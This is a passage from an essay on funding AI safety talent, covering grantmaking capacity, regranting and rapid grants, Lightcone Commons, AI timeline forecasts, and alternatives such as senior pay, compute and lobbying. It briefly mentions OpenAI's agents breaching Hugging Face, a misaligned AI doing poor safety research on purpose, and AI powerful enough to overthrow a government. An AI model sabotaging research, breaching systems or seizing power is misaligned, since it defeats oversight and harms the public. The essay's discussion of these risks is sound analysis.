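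If waiting a year makes money 20% less useful, hiring someone whose grants are 10% worse might well be better than leaving the post empty, provided that supervising them doesn't take too much time from better grantmakers. One commenter proposed hiring more managers, which would help if Coefficient could find them.

Coefficient had extended the deadline because too few people applied, but a rejected applicant later posted an email saying that Coefficient had received over 1,500 applications. That many applications may still include very few suitable people, as AI safety employers have found, so some readers were wrong to conclude from the number that the shortage was imaginary. But a funder that expects to turn away almost everyone should be clearer about whom it wants.

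### Ways to judge more grants with few staff

#### Active grantmaking

Muehlhauser describes active grantmaking as finding an important gap, recruiting a founder to fill it and helping the new project start quickly. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants.

Mendel's best example is Jason Gross, who applied for $10,000 to pay for computing power. Mendel encouraged a more ambitious plan, and eventually gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, which works on mathematical proofs that software does what it should, and got into the startup programme Y Combinator. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high otherwise. Theorem later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its Y Combinator group, but the valuation mostly reflects how much money investors expect it to make, so it is weak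 evidence that Theorem will make AI safer.

Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, points out that busy grantmakers have little time to develop ideas and can only recruit people they know or can find. They may also persuade someone to apply and then have to reject them as unsuitable. Kim, who is designing a course for new grantmakers at BlueDot, proposes that specialists write detailed project plans, so that a funder only has to decide whether an applicant could carry one out.

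The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already does part of this. It pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for shorter ideas, and the writer doesn't have to run the project. The institute then helps find a leader and a donor. This could save grantmakers a lot of time, but the best founders may not want to spend years on somebody else's idea. One commenter who had experience starting projects had found it hard to convey a vision and to find talented people who weren't already doing something equally good.

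#### Temporary recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round in which twelve of the fund's temporary grantmakers, called recommenders, advised Jaan Tallinn. Some advised on general applications and others on special tracks for fairness and freedom.

Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each organisation, with the value falling as the organisation gets more. Software then gives each dollar to the most valuable remaining use. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has donors specify in a similar way how much they want to rely on each recommender. The method is useful because it makes everyone consider how much good additional money would do, instead of whether an organisation is good or bad.

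The process has trouble handling large numbers of applications, though. Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, says recommenders are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round. The 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after an initial filter, which leaves about nine minutes for each. Mowshowitz already knew many of the applicants and spent much longer than 30 hours, sometimes several times as long, but still thought the process was breaking down.

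#### Lightcone Commons

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a platform that uses a similar method but lets evaluators stick to subjects they know instead of looking at everything. Habryka expects them to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started, and 20 to 30 more in each quarterly round. Donors can follow evaluators they trust or choose projects themselves, and nobody can veto anyone else's grant.

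When two donors like the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Suppose one donor has $10 million and would fund a project up to $90,000, while another has $5 million and would fund it up to $120,000. They share the first $90,000, paying $60,000 and $30,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $30,000 alone. This gives donors less reason to hold back and hope that somebody else will pay.

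A donor can give somebody a budget to fund urgent projects immediately, without waiting for the quarterly round. If evaluators later recommend a project, the round repays the budget, and that person can use the money for another grant.

Evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors direct through them, so an evaluator earns $40,000 on $2 million, or about $500 an hour for 80 hours' work. That should attract good people, but it rewards them for winning donors' trust rather than for being right. Some evaluators, including Habryka, also run nonprofits that need donations, and Habryka's nonprofit operates the platform. Donors and other evaluators can see most of the reasoning, which should limit the problem. The platform has decided its first round of grants, which Habryka expected to total $15 million to $25 million, but it will take a year or more to find out how well those projects do.

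#### Regranting and small rapid grants

Manifund gives experts their own budgets to spend, an arrangement called *regranting*. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, puts the budgets at $50,000 to $400,000 and argues that speed is a large part of the benefit. For example, regrantors were the first funders of the research group Timaeus, though not the largest.

By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was about $15,000, which would hardly justify a long investigation by Coefficient. In the 2025 programme, one regrantor gave $32,000 for a three-month career transition into safety research and software engineering, and four regrantors together gave $115,000 to Apart Research, which trains new researchers.

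Regrantors also fund people who are already known. The eight largest projects of the 2025 programme received more than half of its $2 million, and the research organisation Forethought alone got $365,000 from five regrantors. These grants may have been excellent, but experts who know one another can easily favour the same projects.

Regrantors also risk getting the projects everyone else has turned down. Neel Nanda, who gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship, explained that this wasn't a concern in that case because other funders had overlooked the fellowship. A regrantor who knows an applicant personally can often tell whether a project was overlooked or rejected for good reason, and this is a strong reason to use regrantors for individual training grants.

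Rapid grants save time by keeping the stakes low. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a public database of AI safety projects and a $1 million round, enough for 20 to 200 grants of $5,000 to $50,000 each. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* invites experts and the public to comment on applications, which gives donors some evidence to start with. The comments may favor popular applicants over good ones, but a funder can afford some mistakes at $5,000 each.

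Paperwork limits how small a grant can sensibly be. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post noted that a funder's legal and administrative costs grow with the number of grants, whatever their size. If each grant costs $1,000 to process, that is 0.2% of a $500,000 grant and 20% of a $5,000 one.

These methods suit different training grants. Regrantors and rapid grants work well for individuals, because local knowledge matters and little money is lost if a grant fails. A new fellowship needs more money and closer review of its plans, so it suits Lightcone Commons or a large funder. Small budgets could also train new grantmakers. One commenter suggested giving them to promising people, checking the results and giving more to those who do best. This would directly address the shortage of grantmakers, and Coefficient would learn more from a year of someone's grants than from an application form.

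### The effect of one dominant funder

Coefficient is so large that if it misjudges an applicant or overlooks a whole subject, few others can fill the gap. One critic, who had argued with Coefficient staff about their technical priorities, thought that most of them didn't understand the hardest parts of AI alignment well enough to fund the right work. The critic believed that adding one grantmaker with that understanding could roughly double the amount of well-directed money. Whether or not the critic is right, it is uncomfortable for a field to depend so heavily on what a few people in one organisation know.

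Depending on the same funders can also weaken grantees' credibility with outsiders. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines twelve organisations that had called for AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Many had grown with funding from effective altruism, and the same people appeared repeatedly on their boards and staff lists. Bak-Coleman is hostile to the movement, and shared funders don't prove that anyone's findings are biased. Still, a company or government that disliked an evaluator's findings could easily use the connection to dismiss them.

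Stan's example of how much can depend on one grant is Redwood Research, which investigated a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and runs on its grant from Coefficient. Chen says Coefficient's main donor is heavily invested in AI. Even if that is true, it needn't influence Redwood, but an investigator of AI companies would look more independent with several unrelated funders.

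More funders would give unusual applicants more chances. Suppose each of five independent funders has a 20% chance of recognising a good but strange project. The project then has a 67% chance of getting money from at least one of them. But if each funder also has a 10% chance of approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is 41%. A dominant funder is therefore more defensible for projects that could do great harm than for a six-month study grant, where the worst likely result is some wasted time and money.

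Lightcone Commons adds judges more than sources of money, since Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about $15 million of the roughly $24 million on Habryka's tentative list of first-round donors. Applicants will have more places to apply if Anthropic's employees give through it or choose their own funders. If the employees give their money to Coefficient instead, the field will have a much larger budget but still depend largely on one organisation's judgement.

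## Other uses of the money, and how much time training has to pay off

If Anthropic's employees give on the scale they have promised, training will compete with other uses of the money. A funder who pays to train a beginner in 2027 gets little independent research until well into 2028, whereas an experienced recruit or more computing power can help within weeks or months. This delay matters more the sooner AI systems become better than people at safety research.

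### How many years a trainee gets

Suppose a beginner starts training in January 2027 and can work independently from mid-2028. An experienced engineer who starts on the same day needs only three months to learn about the field, and a student needs five years for a doctorate. This is how many years of independent work each could do before AI replaces top researchers:

| AI replaces top researchers at the end of | Experienced engineer | Beginner | Doctoral student |
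|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 2030 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2039 | 12.75 | 11.5 | 8 |

The figures in the last column are slightly too low, because doctoral students produce research during their training. Those in the bottom row are all too high, since few people will stay that long. If the beginner leaves after three years, as in the earlier cost examples, the figures become 0, 2.5 and 3, and any time after mid-2031 adds nothing.

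The imaginary fellowship described earlier cost about $296,000 per additional researcher-year. A 50% chance that AI replaces its graduates before they start would double the expected cost to $593,000, just under the $600,000 at which training stopped being worthwhile in that example. The middle estimate for a real fellowship was already about $560,000, so a 7% chance would raise it above $600,000. But this calculation treats all years of research as equally valuable. Research done shortly before AI replaces researchers may be worth much more than average, which would make fast training more attractive and slow training less so.

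### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

The most alarming recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI might develop. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down a lot. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

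Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues then extend several trends and get dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their fuller model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027, a month after the beginner in the table starts training.

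One of the trends comes from a graph Anthropic recently shared, showing how the percentage of its research and development tasks at each level of automation has changed over time. Extending the trend puts full automation in late 2027, before the beginner in the table would finish training. That date could be too late, because the extrapolation doesn't include any extra speed from automation itself. It could also be too early, because the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

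Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors. Much of their evidence comes from a single company, so their methods could easily all be wrong in the same direction. Less than three months earlier, they had given the acceleration they now think is happening less than a 4% chance, even in their most aggressive forecast. That is a good reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also to doubt that their model predicts such accelerations well.

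Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research for long with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that they could. Full automation would come later than the replacement of top researchers, so the beginner might get well under 11.5 years even if Erdil is right.

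The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's forecast falls between them. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

These forecasters have all recently moved their dates earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that can replace human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Erdil said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that he expected full automation of remote work to take about 30 years. A funder designing an eighteen-month programme should expect the forecasts to change again before anyone finishes it.

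Since nobody knows the date, a funder has to weigh the possibilities. Here are two imaginary funders, one who expects AI to replace researchers soon and one who doesn't:

| | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2039 | Expected years from a beginner | Expected years if the beginner leaves after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects it soon | 50% | 30% | 20% | 3.05 | 1.35 |
| Expects it later | 10% | 30% | 60% | 7.65 | 2.55 |

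The first funder gives the long scenario only a 20% chance, but that scenario accounts for three-quarters of the funder's 3.05 years. In the last column, which is more realistic, the two funders' figures differ by less than a factor of two. Disagreement about timelines therefore affects the value of training less than one might expect, unless trainees stay in the field for a decade.

### Why people might still be useful

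People may have to direct and check AI systems' research long after the systems can do most of it, because no program can confirm, for example, that a new training method makes an AI system honest. In mathematics, a program can do part of the checking. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic used Claude to shorten a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and a proof checker can confirm that the short version works.

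This problem gets worse as AI systems become more capable. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). The hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves, but someone would then have to judge whether it works.

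If checking a piece of research takes a tenth as long as doing it, one person could check the work of ten researchers. A trainee who can check well would then become about ten times as valuable, while one who can't would be worth very little, because AI would do everything else. Eighteen months of training probably isn't enough to learn to make the hardest judgements, especially as MATS Research's interviewees complained that junior engineers often accept badly designed AI code. The need for checking is therefore a better argument for recruiting experienced people than for training beginners.

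*What will be left for us to work on?* argues that society will take decades to adapt to AI, and that this adaptation hasn't really begun even in software engineering. That may well be true of most of the economy, but AI companies adopt AI tools much faster than government departments do. Slow adaptation is therefore a stronger reason to train people for governance than for technical research.

Governments also need staff now. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes the EU, American and British AI agencies as small teams that have to grow quickly. In June 2026, a US executive order directed the government to test new models' hacking abilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. The EU's AI Office gained binding powers over frontier AI that August. A minister is unlikely to let an AI system approve a fine or negotiate a treaty, even if it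 drafts all the documents. Governance work could still need fewer people than it does today. The Institute for Progress has reportedly advertised for one person to do as much as a whole think tank by using AI agents.

A deliberate slowdown would give trainees more time. In the short case, delaying the replacement of researchers from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029 would give the beginner 1.5 years of independent work instead of none. In the middle case, a delay from the end of 2030 to the end of 2032 would increase the total from 2.5 years to 4.5. The extra years might also be unusually valuable, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to use them for safety research. But a funder who gives a two-year slowdown a 25% chance would expect it to add only six months in the middle case and four and a half months in the short one.

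Training experienced people avoids much of the problem. Suppose a three-month course for engineers costs $50,000 per place, including living costs, and gets additional people into safety jobs at the same rate as the earlier programme for experienced engineers. Even if AI replaced researchers at the end of 2027, each additional researcher-year would cost about $231,000 in training. This works only if employers hire the engineers straight away. An eight-month hiring process, like the one a senior applicant described to interviewers, would take up almost all of the nine months they have.

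### What else the money could buy

#### Higher pay for senior people

Senior people from industry can start work almost immediately and supervise juniors who already want jobs. AI companies, however, are hiring people away from other organizations in the field. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes quitting his job at the field's largest funder after almost seven years to help design Claude's character. Higher pay might not have kept him, since only an AI company can offer that job. But it could attract machine-learning researchers who want to do safety work without losing most of their income.

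In the earlier model of supervision, a supervisor cost $400,000 a year. If the real cost is $1 million, 20 new supervisors and 60 juniors at $200,000 each would cost $32 million a year. If the juniors are half as productive as a standard researcher, the group does the work of 50 standard researchers, at $640,000 each. The comparable figure for the imaginary fellowship, including salaries, was $696,000, and its graduates start later. So a funder could pay supervisors two and a half times the assumed salary and still do slightly better than by training people.

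This works only if the supervisors come from outside the field and existing staff don't demand the same salary.

#### Computing power

Computing power makes existing researchers more productive without requiring more hiring or supervision. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. One suggested project is to develop safeguards that survive attempts to remove them by retraining the model. The credits are for Tinker, the company's own service, so the grants may also attract users to it, but the research is useful either way.

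The imaginary fellowship costs $696,000 per researcher-year, so a $50,000 computing credit is better value if it raises a standard researcher's yearly output by more than about 7%. That seems easy to achieve for someone waiting for computing time, but the credit would probably do nothing for a theorist or a policy researcher. A funder can also stop paying for computing power without leaving anyone unemployed.

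The largest gains may come from computing power that no foundation could buy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and making AI more capable. In the model, moving some of the customers' share to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts lower. These results depend on assumptions about how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. But if they are roughly right, persuading companies or regulators to change how they allocate computing power could matter far more than giving computing credits to outside researchers.

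#### AI systems that do safety research

Funders could pay for AI systems to do the work. This would avoid waiting for people to train, and it could eventually use much more money than fellowships can. In *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (Forethought, 2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why spending philanthropic money on AI labour could be valuable once AI progress has become extremely fast.

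People are already doing this on a small scale. Gan's paper has one human author, who directed Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and prioritizes projects that rely mainly on AI.

The main difficulty is deciding whether to trust the results. Gan checked all of Claude's output, which an economist can do for a short paper, but a funder who paid for a thousand such papers would soon run out of people qualified to check them. AI safety also has its own risk, because a system with bad aims could do poor safety research on purpose, and one with good aims might share the blind spots of the model it is studying. For the next year or two, AI labour will probably work best when funders also pay for people who can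 supervise it. It could replace many of the junior researchers whom fellowships train, but not yet the senior people who are already scarce.

#### Lobbying and other advocacy

Some people in the field argued in 2026 that research charities had ample money while lobbying groups didn't, and that individual donors should switch to funding lobbying groups. The imbalance is partly due to American law, which allows charities to do only limited lobbying. Good Ventures, as a private foundation, faces even tighter limits and can't pay for political campaigns. Groups that lobby freely have to rely mostly on individuals and companies, who get no charitable tax deduction for giving to them.

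Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. That estimate covers everything Good Ventures is badly placed to fund, so it doesn't directly measure how well lobbying works. But it supports the idea that individual donors should look first at what the largest funder can't do.

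Policy research is easier to fund. Astralis Foundation offers about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. It welcomes projects that build the field, so a training programme could also apply.

Most lobbying campaigns fail, opponents can spend more, and close association with one political party could turn the other against AI safety. Lobbying also needs experienced political operators, who Zurek thought were scarce. But if a campaign won a slowdown, it would make every trainee more valuable.

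For Coefficient, training and lobbying hardly compete, because Good Ventures can't simply move money from one to the other. An Anthropic employee with freely available cash can choose between them, and there is a good case for choosing lobbying. But shares already promised to charity will mostly come with the same legal limits as other charitable money.

#### Saving for later

Money may buy far more research in a few years than it does now. If AI makes research ten times cheaper by 2028, a donor who waits does better as long as research done then is worth more than a tenth as much as the same research done now. Waiting would also let the donor learn which training programmes work, if any of them publish proper comparisons.

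But some problems can't wait. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems people can leave to an aligned superintelligence, paying particular attention to problems that arise early and opportunities that close early. Keeping the first very powerful systems under control is one of the early problems, because nobody can safely leave it to a system they don't yet trust. Christiano thinks that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Money saved until after such an AI exists might come too late to help.

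The expected surge in donations is another reason to spend now. 80,000 Hours thinks the field could receive about $5 billion a year if Ransohoff's projections are right, which is as much as it had received in total by mid-2026. A dollar saved until then would be a much smaller share of the available money, and the best opportunities might already be funded. Saving therefore makes much more sense as protection in case the donations never come than as a way to build up the field's total budget.

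### What happens if AI shares crash

A pledge of shares is worth whatever the shares sell for. If Anthropic lost 80% of its value, the founders' pledge would fall from about $112 billion to $22 billion. Lockups stop the founders from selling most of their shares for up to a year, so they can't protect the money by selling early. Stan points out the uncomfortable consequence that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices.

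Markets have already been unsteady. According to Mowshowitz, they fell so far in November 2026 that President Trump intervened to get Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reinstated.

Chen wrote the questions about a crash for a strategy meeting in October 2026 and published them in late November with comments from about five people. They raise several different ways it could happen:

- **AI progress stalls.** One commenter thought this would make rapid self-improvement by AI much less imminent. Trainees would then have more years in which to be useful, but funders would have less money to pay them.
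- **A government shuts Anthropic down in favour of a rival.** AI would continue to advance, and much of the money for making it safe would be gone.
- **The whole economy falls with AI.** Some Anthropic employees apparently expect this if AI slows down. Trainees who lost their funding would then struggle to get their old jobs back.

Holding money in AI shares is a particular problem for training, because the money is most likely to disappear when trainees need it. Beginners are most valuable if AI takes a long time to replace researchers, and that is also when AI shares are most likely to have collapsed. If AI advances very fast instead, funders may be extremely rich but have little use for beginners.

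Suppose a funder promises 50 people $40,000 each for training and then a year's salary of $200,000. The total is $12 million, of which $10 million is for salaries. If the funder keeps the salary money in AI shares and the shares fall by 80%, it can pay only ten of the 50 people. If it sells enough shares at the start to hold that money in cash, it can pay all of them. It misses some growth if the shares rise, but if they rise because AI is advancing quickly, the trainees would probably have mattered less.

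The risk of a crash is a reason for funders not to promise money they don't yet have, but even a 10% chance, the estimate one of Chen's commenters got from Claude, isn't a good reason to stop training people. A funder could pay for fewer places and set aside the full cost of each, including a few months of pay for a job search. It should also tell applicants how long the money is guaranteed to last, so that someone with a mortgage doesn't mistake a one-year grant for the start of a secure career.

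### How the best mix changes

A funder with $100 million might reasonably divide it in very different ways depending on when it expects AI to replace top researchers. These amounts are rough judgements based on the comparisons above:

| Use | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training beginners | $0 | $15 million | $35 million |
| Short courses for experienced people | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
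| Senior staff and research managers | $25 million | $30 million | $25 million |
| Computing power and AI labour | $35 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Policy work and governance staff | $30 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cash reserve for trainees and grantees | $0 | $5 million | $10 million |

If AI replaces researchers at the end of 2027, a funder should support work that produces results within months. Even the short courses would have to start almost immediately and admit people employers had already agreed to consider. Policy gets a large share of the money because it could slow AI development and delay that date.

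With three more years, training beginners becomes worthwhile if it takes less than about eighteen months and leads straight into a job, but doctorates still finish too late. The money for senior staff matters most in this case, because without supervisors the beginners would spend their 2.5 useful years looking for work.

If people have until 2039, funders can build up the field slowly. Doctorates and university courses make sense, and trainees have time to become supervisors. Funders also most need a reserve in this case, since AI companies may be worth much less than investors now think.

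Senior staff get at least a quarter of the money in all three columns, so a funder who is very unsure about timelines can start by funding them. Deciding whether to wait before training beginners is harder. If training were delayed by a year, a beginner would lose one of 11.5 possible useful years in the long case, one of 2.5 in the middle case, and none in the short case, where they would have had no useful years anyway. The urgency of training beginners therefore depends mainly on how likely a funder thinks it is that AI will replace researchers around 2030, rather than much sooner or much later.
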